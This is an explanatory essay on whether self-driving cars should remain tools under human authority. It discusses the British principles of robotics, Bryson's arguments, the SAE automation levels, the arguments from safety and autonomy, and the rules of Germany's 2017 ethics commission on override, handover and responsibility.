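# Machines as tools for humans: keeping automated vehicles subordinate to people

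## What does it mean to call a self-driving car a tool?

The subordination principle is the view that machines should remain tools that serve human purposes under human authority, and that humans should answer for what the machines do. Many codes of ethics for robotics and artificial intelligence include a version of it. A self-driving car is a hard case for the principle because it makes decisions on public roads that a human driver used to make.

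*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) contains one of the bluntest statements of the principle, describing robots as "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". In September 2010 two British public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who drafted five rules and put them online in 2011. The 2017 journal paper includes the rules and their original commentary. The second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and requires people to design and operate robots, as far as practicable, within existing law and rights. Under the other four, nobody should design a robot mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security; makers should treat robots as products and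 make them safe and secure; a robot's appearance should not deceive vulnerable users about whether it is a machine; and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

These rules bind the people who design, sell and use robots. They deliberately depart from the best-known rules in the field, the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Asimov's robots must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction; they must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law; and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. The British group thought these laws unworkable. No robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, or understand every order, and Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes. A self-driving car under a strict ban on harm could never drive, because anything that moves in traffic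 puts somebody at some risk. The group's main objection was that Asimov's laws treat the robot as if it were a person, when any law should apply to the humans who build and use it.

The statement "robots are tools" is worded as a description but is mostly a rule about blame. Boden and colleagues hold that if a robot's actions break the law, the legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings, though designer and user may share it. They based this on how Britain treats cars. It keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but has none for cats and dogs, and the group preferred the car's arrangement for robots. They offered their proposals as a "living document" to provoke discussion. Joanna Bryson, one of the fourteen authors, has separately made the stronger claim that people ought to deliberately keep robots as tools, not just that robots are tools now.

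### Four demands in one principle

The word "tool" bundles together several things that people want from a machine. For a car it helps to pull them apart into four.

- People set the machine's purposes. A passenger asks for the railway station and the car goes to the railway station, not to a shop that has paid for the visit.
- A person can overrule or stop it. A driver presses the brake and the cruise control lets go. Such an action, which cancels or replaces what the vehicle's system is doing, is an override.
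- A person answers for what it does. If the car hits a cyclist, some human being or company has to face the claim, and nobody can close the matter by blaming the software.
- People do not have to obey it, or depend on it irreversibly. A town that rebuilt its streets so that only automated cars could use them would fail this demand, however well each car followed instructions.

The British principles explicitly state the demands about purpose and answerability, describing robots as existing to achieve "goals and desires that humans specify". They contain much less about override. The commentary mentions off-switches once, as an example of designing for people's rights, and briefly mentions the interest in stopping a robot that is causing harm. Neither the principles nor the commentary directly addresses obedience or dependence.

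The later Asilomar AI Principles (2017) put more weight on the decision to delegate. Under the principle headed "Human Control", people should choose how, and whether, to hand decisions to AI systems in pursuit of objectives that people have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, explains this with the example of a car. Many people are happy to let a car or a map application choose the route, but fewer would let the car work out that they are hungry and pick the restaurant.

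Familiar machines meet some of the four demands without meeting the others. A lift goes to the floor its passenger chooses but offers no manual control, so the passenger cannot steer it, set its speed or decide which call it answers first. A taxi passenger sets the destination and can ask to get out, but does not control overtaking and is not normally answerable for a collision. A train passenger may be able to pull the emergency brake but have no say in where the train goes. Someone who is not using the machine can also be answerable for it. Boden and colleagues give the example of a parent who buys a robot for a child and is responsible for supervising the child's play.

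Taking out the steering wheel therefore removes only one kind of override. Whether the car is still subordinate to people also depends on the other demands, which need separate answers.

### Who drives at each level

Engineers' common vocabulary for dividing up driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of transport engineers. It separates three layers of decision, a scheme it credits to a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. The strategic layer covers whether to make a trip, when, where and by what route. The tactical layer covers manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to travel. The operational layer covers moving the controls, including the small, split-second corrections to steering and braking that drivers make without thinking.

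SAE's six levels of driving automation cover only manoeuvres and controls. Even at the top level, the standard does not count deciding on the trip as part of the driving task.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who copes when the system cannot go on | If a person asks for control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Person already has it |
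| 1 | Person and system share it | Person | Person | System lets go at once |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | System lets go at once |
| 3 | System | System | Person, usually after a request | System lets go at once |
| 4 | System | System | System | System may delay |
| 5 | System | System | System | System may delay |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The system may hold the lane and the distance to the car in front, but the human must watch the road and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS), the standard's term for the hardware and software together, performs the whole driving task for a sustained period. At Level 3 the person may look away but must be ready for a handover, when the system transfers driving back to them, usually after an alert. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the vehicle cannot continue safely, it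 brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, perhaps on the hard shoulder.

Level 4 differs from Level 5 in its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Level 5 is limited only by conditions that would stop a competent human driver. Levels 1 to 4 all have further limits, which can be very tight. In December 2025, for example, China approved its first two Level 3 cars for sale. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, one may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing.

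The SAE levels record how driving is divided between the person and the system, though people often misread them as a ranking of how clever the car is. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because a closed track is an easy place to drive, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder task. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no test can establish it conclusively. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person expected to take over. Levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park.

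Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* may give the plainest version of the scheme for the person in the seat. It describes automation by when you must drive, when you may and when you may not. On some trips, you must drive if prompted, to keep the car safe. On others, you have to drive only if you want to reach your destination. At the highest level of automation, you never have to drive and are not allowed to.

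The last column of the table matters most for the override demand. Up to Level 3, the system hands over control immediately. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay the handover, and SAE gives sensible examples, such as a car halfway round a tight bend or one in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. The standard also allows a maker to rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. Passengers in a vehicle with no controls may still have an emergency lever or something like it. If they use it, the system determines how to stop, either by pulling over if there is room or by halting in its lane.

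A Level 3 alert is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the demand that people should not have to obey the machine, because the user is supposed to comply with the alert promptly. This seems better described as the user keeping a promise made when switching the system on, but the immediate instruction still comes from the car.

### What is on the road in late 2026

The most ambitious systems in private cars are mostly at Level 2. Мінфін's *Автопілот виходить на європейські дороги* (2026) reports that Germany's motor transport authority has approved a Mercedes-Benz system that follows a navigation route from start to finish, including city junctions and traffic lights. It is due to go on general sale in Germany in the first half of 2027. Tesla's Assisted Driving, previously Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has had Dutch approval since April 2026. Both systems require the driver to keep watching.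 Huawei's driver assistance was in more than two million cars by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為：智慧汽車正出現三大變化* (2026).

Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 in Europe. BMW has dropped it from the 7 Series because too few buyers would pay for it. According to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), buyers could pay about €6,000 for a system that let them look away at up to 60 km/h on approved stretches of motorway, or choose a Level 2 system that lets them take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but requires them to watch the road. Mercedes has left its Level 3 option out of the latest S-Class. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* cites company statements that a faster Level 3 version is still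 in development. China, by contrast, is preparing a second batch of Level 3 approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

Driverless taxis confined to particular service areas fit the description of Level 4. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026) and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so its owner cannot drive it. It carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Kothari gives December 10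 as the launch date for Miami (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla has also begun inviting individuals to buy one, with first deliveries planned for December (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

The taxi fleets also complicate the demand about purposes. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. On those miles, the purpose has to come from the company running the fleet. SAE International allows for this, saying that software in a ride-hailing service may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, within purposes that a human dispatcher or a dispatching company has defined.

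### A tool that makes choices

An automated driving system (ADS) assesses whether a gap in traffic is big enough, predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, and decides when to yield, without anyone on board approving the decision first. If a tool has to be passive, as a hammer is, then no car at Level 3 or above is a tool. The same definition would exclude a lift that works out which call to answer first, yet few people would say that lifts are outside human authority.

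SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because autonomy means self-government in law. According to its standard, even the most advanced automated driving system does not govern itself, since it runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands. SAE also discourages using the word "control" loosely. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the car, when they may only have stopped steering.

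The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, suggests how a machine could make choices and still be a tool. Someone directing a walking robot decides to leave each footstep to the machine, so long as it does not conflict with a higher-level command. Yielding at a junction could be delegated in the same way. But Greene points out that because people build these machines, every decision a machine makes is in some way delegated, so it is unclear what would count as breaking the principle. His answer is that people should have decided deliberately which decisions to leave to the machine. A car could then yield as its maker intended without breaking the principle, but it would break the principle if it began choosing its passengers' destinations because its maker had never considered the matter.

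Greene also worries about how much an instruction leaves out. An employer who tells somebody to solve a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody". Driving is narrower than the open-ended work he has in mind, but "take me to the airport" also leaves out nearly everything that matters to other people on the road. A human driver fills in the rest while driving, but the maker of an ADS has to do it in advance, and pedestrians have delegated nothing to anyone. This is why philosophers who write about meaningful human control ask whether a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, even when nobody is operating it.

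Delegation alone also doesn't distinguish a tool from a servant. A chauffeur pursues the passenger's purpose, chooses the manoeuvres and stops when told to. The difference is that a chauffeur can be held responsible for running a red light, while in the British group's view a robot never can. Calling an automated car a tool therefore depends largely on who can be held responsible, and that may not be enough on its own. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that people don't need meaningful control over everything they do, but that where they lack it, it may be unclear who is responsible.

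## Why should machines stay subordinate to people?

The fullest case for keeping machines as tools comes from Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped to write the British principles. Some other defenders of subordination argue that people should direct their own lives, others that people must be able to correct a machine that errs, and others that only people can answer for harm. These arguments support different demands, and parts of them are strongest for machines that people might mistake for persons. Hardly anyone makes that mistake with a car, so those parts are weaker for automated vehicles.

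### Owners and servants

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) is mainly about artificial companions for the home. But Bryson defines a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action, which also covers an automated car.

1. People design, make and own robots, and they decide what robots aim at, either directly or by deciding how robots learn.
2. People are responsible for what they design and own in this way.
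3. When people treat a robot as a person, they blame it for harm that its makers or owners should answer for, and they give it time and money that would be better spent on other people.
4. People should therefore build, sell and legally treat robots as servants that somebody owns, not as companions of equal standing.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since robots exist only because people decide to build them. Bryson spends most of the chapter defending the third. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and she was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues volunteered that unplugging it would be unethical. She argues that people have limited time and attention for each other, and that they are tempted to spend it on a robot that never minds what they do. She allows that this may sometimes be worthwhile, since isolated old people are healthier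 when they keep a dog, and some might benefit from a robot too.

Bryson's best example about blame is an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. Nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway company has saved a salary, but it has also lowered the standard of service it answers for, from what a reasonable employee could do to what a machine can do. Bryson would keep the ordinary rule for tools, under which the operator is normally at fault for damage and can sue the manufacturer if bad workmanship caused it.

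In the chapter, Bryson explains that by "slaves" she meant owned servants, not owned people, and she assumed everyone agreed that no human may be a slave. She later conceded on her blog that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the title's slogan from her talks. This hardly weakens her argument, because none of her premises depends on the word.

Bryson also argues that nobody should manufacture a robot that is a person, because whoever manufactures a thing will own it, and owning a person is wrong. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) describes this as a duty "not to build AI we are obliged to". Builders can fulfil this duty by backing up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-producing its body, so that nobody need hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. They can also leave out any capacity to suffer. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles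 of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), a commentary on the British rules, compares adding such a capacity to putting faulty brakes on a car.

The philosopher David Gunkel (2019) classifies this position as the view that robots could have rights but should not. That seems a fair description. Bryson's case for ownership covers only machines that nobody can wrong, so the owner of a machine that could suffer could not appeal to it. She says it would be unethical to own the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, whom she regards as modified clones. Some theorists suspect that the intelligence people want from machines cannot exist without pain and social striving. Bryson sees no evidence for that so far, and thinks that if evidence appeared, societies should stop and work out what to permit.

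Little of this applies to cars. Owners may name their cars, but they switch them off without distress. Some philosophers also object to complete control over a machine that looks and acts like a person, because it represents mastery over people even if the machine feels nothing. That objection doesn't apply to cars either. The premise about blame does apply, because a company can blame its software for a crash whether or not anyone mistakes the car for a person.

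### Only people can answer for harm

When a machine injures somebody, the victim may want compensation, an explanation or the punishment of whoever did wrong. A machine has no money and can't be meaningfully punished, so a person or company has to answer for the harm. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for something they couldn't control, so people must keep authority over any machine that can do serious harm. This argument applies to cars as much as to humanoid robots.

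Legal personhood for robots could solve part of the liability problem. In 2016 a draft report to the European Parliament proposed treating sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations, partly to deal with liability. Gunkel (2017) notes in *Mind the gap* that the proposal did not pass as originally written. A robot with legal personhood could hold a fund and pay its victims from it. But somebody would have to put the money in, and a manufacturer whose liability ended with the fund would have less reason to build carefully.

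Responsibility for a machine is less closely tied to authority over it than it first appears. Bryson points out that if a dog or a car kills a child, nobody charges the owner with murder, but the owner can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter for losing control of it. People can therefore be responsible because their control failed. Fairness seems to require only that they could have taken precautions beforehand. Bryson applies the same reasoning to machines that learn, because their designers chose the learning method and had a duty to watch for unexpected behaviour.

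The manufacturer of an automated car can take most of the useful precautions, because it tests the system and chooses its operational design domain. So the accountability argument is a strong reason to require that somebody answer for the car, but a much weaker reason to give the passenger a brake pedal.

Both this argument and Bryson's assume what Gunkel calls the instrumental theory of technology, which he attacks. According to the theory, any technology, from a corkscrew to a jet airliner, is a means to people's ends, and its designer, manufacturer or user is responsible for any harm it causes. On this view, blaming a computer is a logical mistake, because the computer only does what people have set it up to do, and a moral mistake, because it excuses those people.

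Gunkel's objection draws on Marx's distinction between tools and machines. A worker uses a tool, whereas a machine takes over the tools and does what the worker used to do with them. Gunkel thinks the self-driving car may be the best example of the difference, because it is the same kind of vehicle as before but replaces the driver. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that, for the company's proposed design, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system, not anyone on board. If the machine has taken the user's place, there is no user to hold responsible under the theory.

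Gunkel does not think this refutes the theory outright, since lawnmowers and telephones still fit it. Even for cars, though, the argument seems to prove less than he suggests, because a machine can take over somebody's work without taking over their liability. Automatic lifts replaced lift attendants, but a passenger injured by a lift can still sue the building's owner or the lift company. Similarly, the user of an automated car is no longer among the people who might be responsible, but its designer and manufacturer still are.

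It may be hard to work out which people are responsible for what an automated vehicle does. Boddington (2016) observes in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that it can be difficult to identify a robot's exact task within a complex system of agents, and that replacing human agents with robots may affect who counts as responsible. Suppose a mapping supplier, a fleet operator and a carmaker all contribute to a crash. Each may have had too little control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

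### A life directed by someone else

The argument from self-determination is that people have a claim to direct their own lives, and their lives are less their own when outside decisions direct them, even if those decisions are good. A machine that decides for someone, within limits they did not choose, directs part of their life from outside. Machines should therefore act on the purposes of the people they serve and let them make the decisions that matter to them.

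In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) find three kinds of autonomy in a 2020 report by fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission: self-determination in driving decisions, such as when to overtake; the freedom to pursue a good life by getting about; and a say in public decisions about transport. They ask what sort of automation each kind would favour, whereas people discussing automated cars usually take a level of automation as given and ask what it leaves for the human to do.

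Self-determination is a reason for drivers to share control with the car. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that driving styles express moral attitudes, including care for people outside the vehicle. A driver may reasonably want to decide how much room to leave a cyclist or how to behave at a pedestrian crossing. Someone may also want to change route on the spot to avoid a road, perhaps to protect their privacy. A speed control system that the driver could not override in an emergency would also infringe self-determination. Letting users adjust their preferences in advance might restore some of this control, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt it would be enough.

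The freedom to pursue a good life, by contrast, generally favours full automation. Many people cannot drive because of disability or old age, and most of them would be poorly suited to sharing control with a machine, so they gain independence only if the car does everything. Full automation would also free up other travellers' journey time and let them worry less about how far they live from work. But some people enjoy driving and count it as part of a good life, so even this kind of autonomy does not favour full automation for everybody. Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that the two aims are hard to reconcile within SAE's levels, and hope that designers will find new ways for people and cars to share the work.

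A rule that every car must have a capable human at the controls would protect a keen motorist's autonomy but leave a blind person dependent on someone else to drive. Self-determination is therefore an unreliable argument for requiring that people be able to override the machine. It is a better argument for requiring that people set the machine's purposes, since the motorist and the blind passenger both want to choose where they go.

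A car that ignores its passenger is usually following someone else's instruction. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that designers, manufacturers or policymakers may make personal decisions for others with no right or particular competence to do so. Bryson lists the empowerment of governments and corporations among the main threats from AI. Giving every driver the last word would not solve this, because one car's settings affect everyone nearby. That is why a public say in transport matters. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall the social scientist David Collingridge's complaint that road planners asked citizens which route was best but never whether they needed the road.

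Michael Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, objects to the picture of human beings behind such arguments. He argues that the British principles defend an obsolete humanism, and that the simple human beings they are supposed to serve have never existed, or will soon disappear as technology transforms people and their relations with each other. He wants principles for robotics to start from a more flexible idea of what it means to be human that recognises human beings as "plural and contingent".

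The charge is partly persuasive against self-determination. A commuter's preference for a certain route may come from a navigation app, so it is not always clear how much of the purpose is the commuter's own. The conflict between the motorist and the blind passenger also shows the trouble with designing for a single standard human. But Szollosy's point does not seem to help anyone decide who should choose the destination or pay for a crash. People shaped by technology can still object when a car takes them somewhere they did not ask to go.

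### Masters who depend on their machines

An obedient machine can still leave its owner helpless. In the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, the master gives the orders but the slave does the work. Coeckelbergh (2015) discusses a reading in which the master grows ever more vulnerable and dependent on the slave, and adds that the slave has the know-how. In a separate article on "the tragedy of the master", Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem with automation is that people remain masters and risk becoming vulnerable and alienated in that role, rather than that they might become slaves. He does not count watching over a machine as real work, but he does count repairing one, which takes a different kind of knowledge.

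Irreversible dependence is a more serious difficulty for Bryson than the word "slaves". She recommends robots as servants because they extend what people can do, but the more reliable a servant is, the easier it is to forget how to do without one. The owner of an automated car might choose every destination, be able to stop the car at any time and know whom to sue, yet be unable to travel without it. People could therefore become irreversibly dependent on machines even if the demands about purpose, override and answerability were met.

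Aviation adopted automation early and widely, so it offers some evidence of lost skill. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools* describes how the writer Nicholas Carr uses two plane crashes to show what can happen when automation degrades skills and thinking. One was a turboprop flight from Newark to Buffalo in February 2009. The crashes make the danger believable, but two crashes can't show how common it is, or how many other crashes automation prevented.

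Dependence alone also seems too broad a complaint. People in tall buildings depend on lifts, and someone who has never driven loses no driving skill by taking a driverless taxi. Dependence becomes worrying when people can't reverse it, for example if a town closes its bus service and relies on one company's cars. Coeckelbergh himself questions whether comparing people and machines to masters and slaves is a good way to think about technology. He finds it useful mainly because it draws attention to relations between people, including who holds power and who loses their job. For automated taxis, that means considering the drivers they replace as well as the passengers they carry.

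### Correcting a machine that errs

The argument from safety is probably the most familiar one for vehicles.

1. Any machine that acts in the world will sometimes err, or will pursue a goal that its makers specified badly.
2. An error does less harm if somebody can notice it and then stop or correct the machine.
3. People should therefore keep the power to stop and correct machines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler distinguishes an imagined superintelligence, whose self-generated goals diverge from human ones, from systems that are autonomous in a milder sense because people cede significant control to them in some domain. He places self-driving cars in the milder group. The safety argument still applies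 to them, because a car can be dangerous without rebelling, for example by misreading a traffic light.

The second premise holds only if people's corrections are good enough. Suppose passengers in a fleet of driverless taxis press the emergency stop button 1,000 times in a year. In 10 of those cases, the stop prevents a serious collision that the car was about to cause. In the other 990, the car was driving properly, and stopping suddenly risks a rear-end crash. If more than about one in a hundred of those needless stops causes an equally serious crash, the passengers would have been safer without the button.

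More generally, let *p* be the share of interventions in which the machine was making a mistake, *h* the average harm each of those interventions prevents, and *c* the average harm each needless one causes. The power to intervene reduces harm overall when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Better training, or a clearer display of what the car has detected, could raise *p*. Designing the car to pull over gently instead of stopping dead would lower *c*.

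Whether people should have an override depends on how well they perform when they intervene, which a comparison of average crash rates doesn't measure. A car may crash less often than its user and still make rare mistakes that the user would catch. If the user intervenes only then, the two together do better than the car alone, but they may do worse if the user grabs the wheel whenever a lorry comes close.

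People can also correct automated vehicles without being on board or reacting quickly. A manufacturer can change the software after a pattern of near misses, and a regulator can take a whole fleet off the road. The safety argument supports this sort of authority even over a car that drives better than all of its passengers, because a fault in shared software may affect thousands of vehicles at once.

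### Is control worth having for its own sake?

The arguments from self-determination and safety conflict when a car makes fewer mistakes than the person who wants to drive it. In the safety argument, control has only instrumental value, meaning that it is good only for its results, so the argument gives no reason to keep human control if intervention makes the journey more dangerous. The self-determination argument gives at least some control final value, or value for its own sake. On this view, a person loses something when the machine takes over, even if they arrive sooner and unhurt.

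Some kinds of control seem valuable for their own sake. Many philosophers regard self-control as part of virtue or of human dignity, and people admire how a glider pilot handles the aircraft, not only that it lands safely. But control over another adult seems bad in itself, however kindly the controller behaves.

Control over a car could count as self-control if the car is an extension of the person using it. Bryson similarly suggests, for readers who dislike the idea of a servant, that one might think of a robot as part of its owner's extended mind if it has no goals except those it takes from its owner. That fits a motorist who drives their own car over a mountain pass for pleasure, but it fits a robotaxi passenger badly, because the passenger did not choose how the car drives and probably does not know how it works. If the car extends anyone's agency, it is mainly the operating company's,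 and the company's control over its fleet does nothing for the passenger's dignity.

Control also has several parts, which may be valuable for different reasons. A person may be able to choose what a machine does, understand it, watch it, intervene, or switch it off for good. Choosing where to go is plausibly valuable in itself, since it is part of deciding how to live. For most people on most journeys, braking at the right moment is useful only because it prevents a crash, so they would lose little if the car did it for them.

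Even when steering is valuable for its own sake, the risk to other people limits how much that value can justify. A man with failing eyesight who insists on cooking for himself mainly endangers himself, but if he insists on driving, he also endangers cyclists who had no part in his decision. Self-determination is a much better reason for letting people risk their own lives than for letting them impose risks on strangers. If the car would drive more safely than he does, steering would have to matter a great deal to him to outweigh the extra danger. Choosing where to go adds hardly any danger, so it needs no such justification.

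## What did Germany's ethics commission demand of automated cars?

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. *Automated and Connected Driving* (Ethics Commission, 2017) contains the commission's twenty rules, the reasoning behind them and some points on which the members could not agree. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) described the guidelines as the first of their kind in the world. The commission was therefore the first government-appointed body to try to turn the subordination principle into rules for cars, although it wrote mostly about personal autonomy.

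Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a retired federal prosecutor, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. Two members were executives at carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. No member came from a group for cyclists or pedestrians.

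Rule 10 shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on roads, policy and law. This is some evidence against the natural suspicion that carmakers were lenient with themselves. But the commission also compared automated cars to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills somebody, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to reduce the risk.

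### Who has the last word in the car

Under rule 1, automated transport should mainly make roads safer, and its development should respect people's freedom to act on their own responsibility. Under rule 4, lawmakers should give people as much freedom of choice as is compatible with the freedom and safety of others. Both rules give engineers little specific guidance on what to build. When the report came out, the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* quoted an expert who said that other groups had already described many of the rules as fairly abstract goals, and that achieving them would take much more work.

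The rules about sharing control are more specific.

- Rule 16: It must be clear at every moment whether the car is driverless or has a driver who remains accountable and can overrule the system. The car should keep a record of who was responsible when, especially during handovers.
- Rule 17: Designers should make abrupt emergency handovers almost unnecessary, and systems should adapt to the way people communicate instead of making people do most of the adapting.
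- Rule 19: In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help.

If heavy rain starts to blind the sensors of a car driving itself along a motorway, the car should detect the problem early enough to give the driver time to take over. An abrupt handover would be dangerous, and the commission added that it would defeat the purpose of the system, because a driver who might have to take over without notice could never do anything else. If there is no time for a handover, the commission wanted the car to keep control until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

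Under Rule 19, the car decides only how to stop, and only when nobody is ready to decide instead. These limits make the rule easier to reconcile with human authority, even though it applies when the stakes are highest. But the commission did not settle what should happen if the driver grabs the wheel while the car is stopping. Rule 16 suggests that the driver should have control, whereas the chapter on divided responsibility would leave it with the vehicle.

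Another chapter considers whether drivers should be free to take control back from a machine that drives better than they do. The commission held that autonomous people may make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit. It thought a state that used technology to prevent such behaviour for citizens' own good would undermine a liberal society. It was even wary of insurers basing premiums on how people drive. It concluded that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", and left the balance to democratic decisions and fundamental rights.

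The examples are badly chosen, since aggressive driving endangers other people and rule 4 already limits freedom in such cases. The chapter better supports the narrower claim that a machine's superior safety record does not by itself settle who should decide, but it offers no test for when safety should take priority.

### Choices a programmer should not make

Rule 8 concerns decisions between one human life and another. The commission imagined a car that detects children playing ahead on a hillside road. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning system would have to make that choice. The commission objected that even if the programmer chose correctly, someone else would have decided whether the driver lives.

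The commission also had a legal reason. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges this afterwards, from the particular circumstances, and its judgement is hard to turn into a general instruction beforehand. Under rule 8, engineers should therefore build systems to avoid accidents, and should not standardise them to replace a morally capable driver's decision.

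A car with no driver still has to respond to danger, so the commission accepted some programming of its response. Rule 7 puts human safety before animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against each other, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

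The objection to letting outsiders decide is strongest for private motorists, who would otherwise have decided for themselves. It is weaker for taxi passengers, because the driver would have decided for them anyway.

### Advice, commands and compulsion

The British principles of robotics barely addressed whether people should have to obey machines. The Ethics Commission devoted a chapter to the question, distinguishing systems that advise from systems that command. A system that warns tired drivers doesn't threaten their autonomy, because they can ignore it. The commission was more critical of a car that refuses to start because its driver has not taken the required breaks on a long trip. It compared the car to a care robot, which helps a patient by laying out medicine but may deprive the patient of the right to decide if it forces them to take it. Similarly, people should be able to decide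 for themselves whether to get into their car when tired.

The comparison is weak, because a tired driver may kill a stranger. The commission also wavered on binding commands. Early in the chapter it suggested that legislators might weigh them, but by the end it called them incompatible with the idea of an autonomous human being. Perhaps the most defensible position is that a parliament may order tired drivers off the road, but a manufacturer may not do so on its own authority.

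Under Rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems may be a social and ethical duty if they would prevent harm. But legally requiring people to use them, or making them practically inescapable, is "ethically questionable" if it means submitting to technological imperatives. The commission did not want people reduced to parts of a network.

The two halves of the rule are compatible, because the state may have a duty to allow automated cars onto the road without anybody having a duty to ride in one. The commission argued that freedom to use a technology includes freedom not to use it, and that compulsion would severely limit people's opportunities for development, including their enjoyment of driving. A general gain in safety could not justify compulsion on its own. Because the rule also refers to practical inescapability, it covers more than legal bans. It would apply, for instance, to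 a town that redesigned its streets for automated cars alone.

Another part of the report makes this position harder to defend. To justify programming that minimises the number of injuries, the commission compared it to compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance, but it is in everyone's interest beforehand because it lowers the overall risk. The same reasoning would seem to support compulsory automation if it made every road user safer. The commission could have replied that a vaccination takes only a moment, while giving up driving changes daily life permanently, but it did not.

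In the chapter headed "No irreversible subjugation to technical systems", the commission feared that people would lose skills that need constant practice, in medical operations as well as in driving, until they could no longer act without the machine. Despite its title, the chapter proposes no way to prevent this. Rule 20 would have driving lessons cover the proper use of automated systems, but that is different from keeping people able to drive without them.

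Society could also become dependent on the infrastructure around the car. An automated car can use its own sensors or take information from roadside equipment, other vehicles and central servers, such as a warning of a traffic jam over the brow of a hill. At the extreme, this could lead to central control of all road traffic, as on the railways and in aviation. The commission could not tell whether that would ever be possible or useful. Under rule 13, central control is ethically questionable unless the system can safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control. The commission worried that people could misuse centralised power even if every car obeyed its instructions.

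### What the European experts added

Three years later, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) also made twenty recommendations, this time to the European Commission, and grouped them under road safety, data ethics and responsibility. Santoni De Sio (2021), a member of the group, rearranged them under eight philosophical themes, with freedom and human control listed separately.

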